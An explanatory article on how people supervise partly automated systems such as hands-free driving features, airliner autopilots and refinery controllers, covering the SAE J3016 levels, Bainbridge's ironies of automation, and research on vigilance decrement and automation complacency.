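# Human supervision of partially automated systems

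## What supervising a partly automated system involves

In *partial automation*, a machine does much of a task while a person stays responsible for the rest, which includes watching for the machine's failures and taking control when they happen. That person is the *supervisor*, whatever their job title. Cars that steer themselves on motorways, airliners on autopilot, and many refineries and power stations work this way. Psychologists and engineers have studied the supervisor's role since at least the 1970s, and many of their findings are discouraging.

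### Three supervisors at work

When Ford's BlueCruise runs in hands-free mode, the car holds its lane, keeps the speed the driver has set and slows down behind slower traffic. In the United States, this mode works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways, at up to 80 mph. Limits like these make up a feature's *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. The driver must watch the road, spot hazards, and steer or brake when the automation does not. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system alerts a driver who looks away for five seconds. Engineers call this combination of sensors, software and alerts a *driver monitoring system*. These details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two collisions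 that killed three people in early 2024.

Two pilots share the job of supervising an airliner's automation. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that advises airlines but does not bind them, explains how the pilots should divide the job. The "pilot flying" counts as controlling the aircraft even when the autopilot is on, and the other pilot is the "pilot monitoring". Both keep comparing the aircraft's actual path with the path they expect. In one of the FAA's examples, a pilot changes an entry in the flight computer and expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft starts to roll left, power increases and the nose comes up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and the automatic throttle and flies back to the correct path by hand. Supervision can also mean leaving the automation alone, as in another example where it responds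 to a wind-shear warning and the pilot checks the response and decides not to intervene.

A refinery operator in a control room might watch the displays for a distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fuels by boiling it. Automatic controllers hold the temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. The operator occasionally adjusts a target, answers alarms and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plants where normal running and shut-down are automatic but people handle start-up and abnormal conditions.

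Engineers call what all these people do *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) takes the name from the way a boss gives general directions and leaves the details to staff. In its definition, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. A control loop is the cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference, as cruise control does with speed. The supervisor works in a slower outer cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from what happened. Sheridan's *Automation* puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, since people usually have to work out what is wrong before they can do anything useful about it.

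### Monitoring and taking over

Monitoring and intervening are different tasks, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other. A driver may see a stopped lorry in good time but then swerve into the next lane. A pilot who flies well by hand may miss that the autopilot has changed mode. An assessor therefore has to check separately whether a person can tell that something is wrong and whether they can then carry out a *takeover*. A takeover means resuming control, whether or not the system has asked for it.

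Both jobs depend on knowing what the system is doing now. A supervisor who lacks that knowledge because the automation has been doing the work is *out of the loop*. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) traced the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and found that researchers had since used it inconsistently. Some meant that the driver's hands were off the wheel, others that the driver wasn't paying attention to the road. Their definition for drivers combines physical control and monitoring. A driver who is doing both is in the loop. A driver who has given up the controls but still monitors is "on the loop", which is the closest a supervisor can get to being in the loop while the automation runs. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They use "monitoring" to mean understanding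 how the situation will develop as well as watching the road.

Merat and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the manual control loop noticed changes in an aircraft's handling later than pilots who had stayed in it, and recovered less well. They thought it was still an open question how far such findings from aviation apply to drivers on real roads.

### Capability, reliability and predictability

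How hard automation is to supervise depends on its properties, including three that people easily confuse. Its *capability ceiling* is the hardest situation it can handle at its best. Its *reliability* is how rarely it fails in the conditions it is meant for. Its *predictability* is how well the supervisor can tell in advance where, when and how it will fail, either from experience or from its warnings.

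A more capable system can be harder to supervise if its failures are less predictable. Suppose lane-keeping system A copes with motorways, country lanes, heavy rain and roadworks, while system B copes only with motorways and always stops steering, with a chime, where roadworks begin. In this invented example, over 10,000 km of motorway, A drifts out of its lane ten times at unpredictable places, and B stops steering at roadworks fifty times. A is more capable and fails less often, but its driver has to watch all 10,000 km with equal care to catch the ten drifts. B's driver sees the roadworks signs and has hands on the wheel before the chime. Measured reliability also depends on how the maker defines the operational design domain. If B's maker excludes roadworks, the fifty stops no longer count as failures and B becomes perfectly reliable by this measure, though it drives exactly as before.

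For anyone choosing between A and B, how rarely and how predictably the automation fails may often matter more than the hardest task it can do. This claim needs testing, but engineering practice leans that way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control treat reliability, and wrote that failures people can foresee are better than failures they cannot, even when the unforeseeable ones are rare. They also tested 15 AI models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They define predictability more narrowly than this section does, by whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate, so a model that reports 80 per cent confidence should succeed 80 per cent of the time. B's driver can predict its failures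 without such a report. They took the preference for expected failures from engineering and did not test it on people supervising automated systems.

A regular pattern of failure makes a system easier to supervise only if the supervisor knows the pattern. BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control to manage speed and distance. Ford designed that component so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle it detects unless it has also detected that vehicle moving. Ford did this because at high speed the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car, and braking suddenly for nothing is dangerous. The NTSB found that the owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. In one of the two collisions, a car in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at about 75 mph, and neither the driver nor the system had braked. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the driver's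 distraction, and named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper remains the classic account of why this work is hard. It is an argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment. It starts with designers who think operators are unreliable, and who therefore automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that were too difficult to automate. Nobody planned these leftover tasks as a job, so they can be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them.

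An operator's physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new level of output with few adjustments, and the plant settles smoothly, whereas a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails, which is also when the plant is probably misbehaving and needs better handling than usual. The operator may not even be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his or her own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also develops through use and fades without it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

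A supervisor also needs to know the present state of the process, and this knowledge takes time to build. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind predictions and decisions they expected to need, more than a list of readings. A supervisor who has to act quickly has none of this and must rely on the minimal information available.

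Bainbridge thought a supervisor could not watch closely all the time. Citing early vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. The traditional remedy for inattention is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

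A plant's owner installs an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables by more exact criteria. For the same reason, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the owner installed the controller because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why the supervisor's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

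This step applies more strongly to some supervisors than to others. A driver can see that the car is heading for a parked lorry without recomputing the steering. An operator watching a controller balance dozens of flows, or a crew relying on a flight computer's calculations, is much closer to the case Bainbridge had in mind. The FAA recommends that pilots use "reasonableness checks", quick comparisons against rules of thumb, which are meant to catch gross errors and can miss subtle ones.

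Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, but good controllers tend to hide faults by compensating for them. If a tank springs a slow leak, for example, the controller gradually opens the inlet valve to hold the level. The display shows a steady level until the valve can open no further and the level drops. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements such as that valve's, and she rejected "graceful degradation", a gradual loss of performance, as an aim for computers. Rabanser and colleagues count graceful degradation as a virtue, but the disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Bainbridge objected to decline that the operator cannot see, so a machine that keeps working in part and clearly signals what it has lost would satisfy both.

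She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators get hardly any practice at a plant that almost never needs them. Greater reliability therefore leaves supervisors less ready for each failure, a drawback that greater predictability does not obviously share.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates the irony in terms of capability, arguing that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. This wording blurs the distinction between capability and reliability. In Bainbridge's argument, operators lose practice and attention because a reliable system seldom requires them to act. A very simple controller that fails once in five years would leave its operator as out of practice as a sophisticated one with the same failure rate. Only the difficulty of checking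 the machine's decisions comes from how well it makes them.

### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone who designs, approves or audits a supervised system has to work through a series of questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Who does what? Someone has to write down which tasks belong to the automation, which belong to the person, and in what conditions that division holds.
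2. Will the supervisor notice a failure? The hardest case is a *silent failure*, one that the automation neither detects nor announces. Detection of rare signals declines as a watch goes on (the *vigilance decrement*), and people come to check automation less often than its failure rate warrants (*automation complacency*).
3. Is there time to take over? The *time budget* runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment at which action can prevent harm.
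4. Does the supervisor still have the skills to take over, and what will keep them alive?
5. Would more capable automation make the whole safer, counting the person as well as the machine?
6. Can the designer make the failures predictable, and does the supervisor actually learn the pattern?
7. What will keep a driver attentive through hours in which nothing happens?
8. When a plant goes wrong, do the control-room alarms lead the operator to the fault or bury it?
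9. Is the system as safe in service as its assessors expected?

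## Deciding who does what with the SAE J3016 levels

For cars, the usual way to specify who does what is J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. SAE wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose version differs only in its number and minor editorial details. ISO still lists the 2021 edition as the published one, though DIN, the German standards institute, records that work on a replacement began in August 2023.

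The SAE levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway feature at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4. The car operates at the level of whichever feature is in use.

### The parts of the driving task

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes choosing a destination or a route.

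Steering and speed control count as driving automation only if they are *sustained*, meaning that the feature keeps working both between and during events on the road. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other feature is Level 0. So is a car with only conventional cruise control, which holds its set speed whatever the car in front does. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of the standard, wrongly gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1. SAE International leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only briefly, in potentially hazardous situations. The Level 1 feature is lane centring, which steers continuously.

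*Object and event detection and response* means noticing and recognising things such as a stopped lorry or a pedestrian, preparing to respond, and responding. Level 1 and 2 features do a little of this, as when adaptive cruise control detects the car ahead and slows down, and the driver has to do the rest. J3016 does not require the manufacturer to list what is left to the driver, so in practice the driver has to watch for everything.

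*Fallback* is the response when the automation can no longer perform its share of the driving, because something has broken or the car is leaving its operational design domain. A person may carry on driving by hand. Otherwise the person or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in the lane. A system that drives well may still be incapable of fallback, for example because it has no second electrical supply to let it pull over when the main one fails.

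SAE's definition of "system failure" is narrower than a supervisor might expect. It covers malfunctions, but not temporary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that come from the limits of its design. BlueCruise did not brake for the stationary car because Ford had designed it that way, so this was not a system failure under SAE's definition, even though the driver has to catch such a lapse just as they would a malfunction.

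The operational design domain is separate from the level, and a proper description of a feature gives both, such as "Level 2, on mapped limited-access highways, up to 80 mph". Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. J3016 requires Level 3 and 4 features to prevent use outside their domain, but does not require this of Level 1 and 2 features. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that Level 2 features should enforce their limits too, since a driver can hardly judge how faded a lane marking can get before the camera loses it.

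### The six levels

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
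| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 5, "unlimited" means anywhere in the car's region that a driver of ordinary skill could reasonably drive. The car may still pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood.

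### Between Level 2 and Level 3

At Level 2 the driver watches the road constantly and must be ready to steer or brake without warning. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person, whom SAE calls the *fallback-ready user*, may attend to something else but must take over promptly when the system issues a *request to intervene*. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and UN rules for Level 3 cars define this period more specifically.

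Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 in SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Her example was Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free feature, which uses a camera to check the driver's attention. It is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the driver has to keep watching. A Level 3 system, she said, must itself manage every situation in which safety depends on a quick response and hand over only afterwards, because giving a person control in the middle of an emergency would make no sense.

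Level 2 therefore allows the system to fail without warning and makes the driver responsible for catching failures. At Level 3, the manufacturer promises that the system will detect its own failures and warn the driver in time.

A Level 3 user must also respond to obvious mechanical faults, whether or not the system reports them, so the user may read a message but may not sleep. In one of SAE's examples, a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic, and the user is supposed to feel the car pull to the left and steer it onto the shoulder. The user is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror.

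A user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user in SAE's terms, just as a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. These roles describe what the design expects of people, so they are not evidence that anyone in the car is ready to meet those expectations.

### A motorway trip with roadworks ahead

Suppose a driver joins a motorway, travels 40 km, and reaches roadworks where cones close one lane and temporary markings shift the others. The car is using one feature, and its operational design domain excludes roadworks. The table lists the person's duties at each moment of the trip.

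| Moment | Level 1 (adaptive cruise control) | Level 2 (with lane centring as well) | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the motorway | Drive, then decide whether conditions suit the feature | Drive, then decide whether conditions suit the feature | Drive, then switch on the system, which works only inside its domain | Drive, then switch on the system, which works only inside its domain |
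| Open road | Steer, watch the road and check the gap to the car ahead | Watch the road and the feature, ready to steer or brake | Stay awake, in the seat and able to respond | Nothing |
| A lorry ahead drops part of its load | Brake or steer around it | Brake or steer around it without waiting for a warning | Nothing, since the system must cope | Nothing, since the system must cope |
| A sign gives 2 km to the roadworks | Read it, slow down and choose a lane | Read it and get ready to drive by hand | Nothing until the request to intervene, then take over promptly | Nothing, though the car may suggest taking over |
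| Cones and temporary markings | Drive by hand | Drive by hand | Drive by hand | Drive by hand, or let the car stop before it gets there |
| Clear road again | Decide whether to switch the feature back on | Decide whether to switch the feature back on | Switch the system back on, if wanted | Switch the system back on, if wanted |

The levels also differ in what happens if the person does nothing at the roadworks. A car using a Level 1 or 2 feature may keep going towards the cones, although some Level 2 cars brake to a halt when the driver does not seem to be supervising. A Level 3 car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback, because fallback at Level 3 is the person's job. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, so its passenger can sleep.

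If the lane lines disappear for a short stretch of roadworks, a Level 3 system may continue by using its map or following the car in front, and issue a request to intervene only if the gap is too long. A driverless Level 4 vehicle may meet unannounced roadworks and be unable to find a way round them. In SAE's example, a person at a remote centre sends it a new path, which it then drives by itself, so it remains Level 4. If that person steered it with a joystick instead, Wendling explained, it would be Level 3, because a human would be performing the fallback.

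The hypothetical lane-keeping system B is Level 2, no matter how predictable its failures are. It disengages as soon as its chime sounds, rather than several seconds later, so someone must already be watching.

### Design intent, not performance

SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns the level to reflect what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user. SAE considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 if it encounters one road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and sometimes takes over.

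A car might drive from its owner's house to the office every morning, turning at junctions and stopping at red lights, and need help perhaps twice a year. It is still Level 2 if the manufacturer requires the driver to supervise. Koopman notes that such a car might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi.

He regards this as a loophole. Many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards, so a company can avoid them by putting a person in charge of a nearly driverless car and declaring it Level 2. J3016 gives regulators a partial answer, since a Level 4 design remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. But that classification depends on what the company intends to build, and the company itself reports that.

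Wendling expected legal liability and rival firms to keep manufacturers honest. She had in mind a company that sells a Level 2 feature as Level 3 and so takes on duties its product cannot perform and may have to pay for the crashes. Liability does much less to discourage a company from understating its level, because that leaves more of the duties with the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats a level and its domain together as the developer's promise to the public. At Level 2 the developer promises only help with steering and speed.

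An assessor can still get something useful from the label, namely a list of duties to check. At Level 2 the driver must:

- do every part of the driving task that the feature does not;
- supervise the feature and intervene when necessary;
- judge when it is appropriate to switch it on or off;
- take over the whole task immediately whenever the situation requires it.

J3016 offers no method for finding out whether an ordinary person can do these things for two hours on a motorway.

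### Objections to the levels

SAE says its level numbers are only names for categories and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. But the numbers rise from "no automation" to "full automation", so they look like a ranking, and Kim and colleagues found that people use them as one. Their evidence came from a three-hour workshop with seven experts based in Europe and a selection of news articles, advertisements and owner's manuals, which is enough to show that the habit exists but not how common it is. They also cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market, in which 92 per cent of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car. Feature names containing words like "pilot" may have done more than the SAE numbers to create that belief.

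SAE is right that the levels don't rank safety or sophistication, but its disclaimer is on page 36 of a document for engineers. The disclaimer also goes a little too far, because the levels do have an order. The system takes over one more duty at each step from 0 to 4, and at Level 5 the limits on where it can drive disappear.

Some suppliers advertise "Level 2+" systems, meaning ones more capable than ordinary lane centring with cruise control. Wendling responded, "There are no in-betweens!" J3016 rules out fractions such as 2.5 because they would blur who has which duty. New UN rules from January 2026 let driver-assistance systems start some manoeuvres themselves. The Hungarian motoring site Vezess reported that people in the trade call this "Level 2++", while the law still treats it as Level 2. SAE has the better argument, because the plus signs take no duty away from the driver. The more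 capable systems may even make that duty harder. In Koopman's hypothetical example, a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and its driver is unlikely to be ready to brake at the thousandth.

A more serious problem for supervisors is that a level doesn't indicate how often a system fails or how visible its failures are. The two invented lane-keeping systems, A with its unpredictable drifts and B with its chime, would both be Level 2. Koopman argues that a car that automatically stops at almost all red lights is more dangerous than one that never does, because the driver of the second car knows that stopping is their job. Both cars could be Level 2, and the first would look better in advertising. SAE replies that J3016 is a classification and isn't meant to measure performance. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't justify regulators or buyers treating a level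 as evidence of safety.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to using a single number for what the system can do, where it can do it and what the person must do. SAE acknowledges in the standard that, for simplicity, it combines the system's role and its operating conditions into one set of levels, and it asks people to state the operational design domain separately. Kim and colleagues would keep the dimensions separate for experts and give the public four plain categories: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. They concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Their scheme would not show failure rates either, so anyone approving a system should ask for three figures in addition to the level and the domain: how often the driver has to step in, the share of those occasions on which the system gives a warning, and how far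 in advance the warning comes.

Drivers may never see a system's SAE level. Kim and colleagues found that owner's manuals for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise, used the manufacturers' own product names instead of SAE levels. SAE expects manuals, among other means, to explain what a feature can and cannot do. BlueCruise's manual fell short of that because of the gap in its information about stationary vehicles.

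### Scales for aircraft, plants and other machines

J3016 does not transfer easily to a cockpit or a control room, since nobody steers a distillation column. Engineers there can use older and more general scales. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known one for remotely operated undersea vehicles, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It grades who makes a decision and how much the computer tells the person about it. In a later and widely used wording, the ten levels are roughly these:

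1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
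10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The upper half of this scale distinguishes systems by whether they show the human what they have done, which J3016 mostly leaves out. An autopilot that changes mode and always displays the change is at level 7, and one that makes the same change without showing it is at level 8 or 9. The aircraft flies the same way in both cases, but the second autopilot is much harder to supervise.

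However, the scale does not cover fallback, and a high number does not mean that the person can stop watching. Lane centring steers without the driver's approval, which puts it at about level 7, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Kim and colleagues report proposals to adapt the ten levels for cars, partly because J3016 has no good category for shared control, in which the driver and the system both turn the wheel and the driver can feel the system's effort through it.

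A single number also works badly for a machine that automates one part of a job heavily and another part hardly at all. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, works out which is a threat and instructs the crew to climb or descend. On most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre, so automation is high in the first three stages and low in the last. A refinery's alarm system gathers readings from thousands of sensors and compares them with limits, but leaves the choice and the action to the operator.

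Parasuraman and his colleagues also suggested how to choose the level of automation for each stage. The designer first considers how the automation would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Reliability therefore helps determine how much to automate, whereas J3016 doesn't use it to classify systems. A plant or airline that describes its automation by these four stages should add a column from J3016 naming the person or system that takes over when each stage fails.

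## Estimating whether the supervisor will notice a failure

At Level 2, a driver has to catch failures that the car does not announce, and pilots and plant operators often have the same duty. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of monitoring. From their experiments, an assessor can estimate only roughly how many failures a supervisor will miss, but can tell fairly well what raises or lowers that number.

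### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen hunted submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more of the blips as a flight went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his laboratory version of the job, the clock test, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

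Later researchers found the same vigilance decrement in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. A motorist who supervises for an hour therefore spends most of it at the lower level of vigilance.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, uses signal detection theory to separate three reasons an observer may miss a signal. The observer's sensitivity may drop, making a signal harder to tell from a harmless event. The observer may adopt a stricter criterion and want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Or the observer's attention may lapse through looking away, dozing or daydreaming. Researchers count false alarms as well as hits, because someone with a stricter criterion makes fewer of both. Lapses of attention also reduce both, so they are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two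 causes. After 75 years, psychologists still disagree about how much each cause contributes.

A stricter criterion may be a reasonable response to experience. The National Academies suggest that observers adopt one as they learn how rare signals are, and the supervisor of a very reliable machine likewise learns that failures are rare. An operator who has seen a gauge flicker harmlessly a hundred times will wait a little longer before acting on the next flicker, and will respond late if it indicates a real failure.

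Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An assessor should therefore give little weight to an instruction in the owner's manual to stay alert at all times.

### The constant-reliability experiment

The volunteers in the clock test had one task and no automation, but most supervisors have other work and a machine that does most of the detecting. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments on this situation, in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions.

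In the first experiment, each person kept the aircraft on target by hand, managed its fuel, and supervised an automated routine that monitored the engine gauges for faults, all at the same time. When the routine missed a fault, the person had to catch it. The routine caught about 88 per cent of the faults throughout for some people, and a little over half for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

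After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose routine varied in reliability detected 82 per cent. In the second experiment, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected nearly 100 per cent whether or not the routine's reliability varied. People could evidently see the faults, but missed them when other work competed for their attention and they had no particular reason to look. Parasuraman and colleagues called these results the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

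By a rough calculation, fewer faults get past the person and the machine together when the machine's reliability varies. A routine that always catches 88 per cent of faults misses 12 in every 100, and if its supervisor misses two-thirds of those, about 8 go undetected. The varying routine caught roughly 70 per cent on average and so missed 30 in 100, but its supervisors missed only 18 per cent of those, so about 5 went undetected. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the 33 per cent detection rate applies equally to supervisors of the better and the worse constant routines. It also does not justify making machines erratic on purpose, because supervisors of the varying routine had more than twice as many failures to catch, and by a common rule of thumb a decision aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than none.

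Even the better routine missed one fault in eight, which would be unacceptable in an autopilot. To get closer to real failure rates, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once per session in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). When people also had to fly and manage fuel, only about half noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. This is probably the most relevant laboratory result for cars and aircraft, where a supervisor may go years between serious failures.

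In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing studies and found complacency in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, as in the 1993 experiments.

### Drivers watching for the automation's mistakes

*Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system* (de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) reports a study in which 20 people rode in a simulated car that controlled its own speed in a convoy. The automation then failed, and unless the driver took over, the car ended up 10 centimetres behind the one in front. Only half of the drivers took over. With so few people, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. The figure also doesn't separate drivers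 who did not notice the gap closing from those who noticed but trusted the system to deal with it. Only a more conspicuous failure would help the first group, and de Waard and colleagues recommended that failures be salient. They added that drivers should not have a passive role if they are expected to reclaim control.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) studied drivers in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The drivers' only task was to watch for hazards that the automation could not detect. As the drive went on, they found fewer of the hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did find. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

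The same team then tested 60 drivers, whose average age was just under 20. Their car held its lane at 60 mph on a foggy road, and another car was waiting at each junction. Drivers had to press a button when they saw a waiting car with its nose dangerously far into the lane, as about one in 19 had. The detection rate fell mainly between the first ten minutes and the second ten. It was lower throughout when junctions came every two seconds instead of every four, and when drivers could not tell which side the next car would be on. The lead author, Eric Greenlee, told Rice University (2019) that drivers were failing to stay alert and ready to take over, and that this got worse with time.

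Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, so the task resembles Mackworth's clock test more than motorway driving, where a stationary lorry may be in view for many seconds. The trend over time probably transfers to real roads better than the percentages do. The decline is also a different problem from complacency, since these drivers got worse even though they had handed over their phones and had no second task. An assessor therefore has to allow for drivers who tire while checking conscientiously, as well as those who stop checking.

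A driver may also notice a failure by touch. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake traffic on a simulated country road while the automation helped to steer. In one mode, the driver and the automation both steered continuously, so the driver could feel how the automation was steering. In the other, the automation gave way whenever the driver pushed hard enough. Every automated run included a silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected the rider.

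In one experiment, drivers felt less understood by the car the more their effort on the wheel conflicted with the automation's. They disliked a wheel that resisted them but welcomed gentle guidance that matched their intentions. A tug on the wheel might well alert a driver who is looking elsewhere to a disagreement with the automation, but the experiment was not designed to show that. Each run lasted about 100 seconds, and the researchers had warned everyone that the automation might cause collisions. Because these drivers expected a failure every couple of minutes, the results cannot show how often they would catch one in a year of commuting.

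### Constant reliability and predictable failure

The 1993 result is consistent with the claim that predictable automation is easier to supervise, even though people supervised the steadiest routines worst. Only the success rate of those routines was constant, and nobody could predict which fault a routine would miss next. Supervisors can use a steady rate to estimate roughly how often they need to check, but not when.

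If a driver using one of the invented lane-keeping systems can watch closely for only 1,000 km of a 10,000 km journey, they will on average be watching closely during one of system A's ten unpredictable drifts. If each set of roadworks needs a kilometre of close attention, a driver using system B can cover all fifty stops and have 950 km of close watching left.

Laboratory evidence also supports this. The National Academies report that people detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals come at regular intervals, and less well when they do not know where a signal will appear. In the foggy-road experiment, drivers caught more of the dangerous cars when waiting cars strictly alternated between the left and right. Drivers could then predict where to look but not which car was dangerous, so alternation is a weaker kind of predictability than B's chime at roadworks. Detection still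 declined over the drive, and the researchers found no clear sign that alternation slowed the decline.

Predictability also has a drawback. According to the National Academies, people who know where signals are likely tend to concentrate on those places. Presumably they watch other places less. B's driver may relax completely between roadworks and be less ready to respond than A's driver if B ever drifts on the open road. Predictable failures therefore help the supervisor only if nearly all the dangerous failures fit the pattern, and a manufacturer who relies on that pattern should have to show how rare the exceptions are.

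### Evidence that supervisors stay alert

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, looked for complacency and did not find it. They had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out conflicts, meaning aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. The aid missed two conflicts, one early in the session and one near the end. The researchers expected students with the aid to rely on it and do worse on those two. Out of 40 chances to detect them (two for each of 20 students), the group with the aid detected 35 and the group without it detected 36.

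The samples were too small to rule out a drop of ten or fifteen percentage points. People with the aid did take longer to notice the first missed conflict, averaging 28 seconds compared with 14 seconds for those without it, but the gap had nearly closed by the end of the session. A 14-second delay may be acceptable for a controller, but it is usually too long for a driver.

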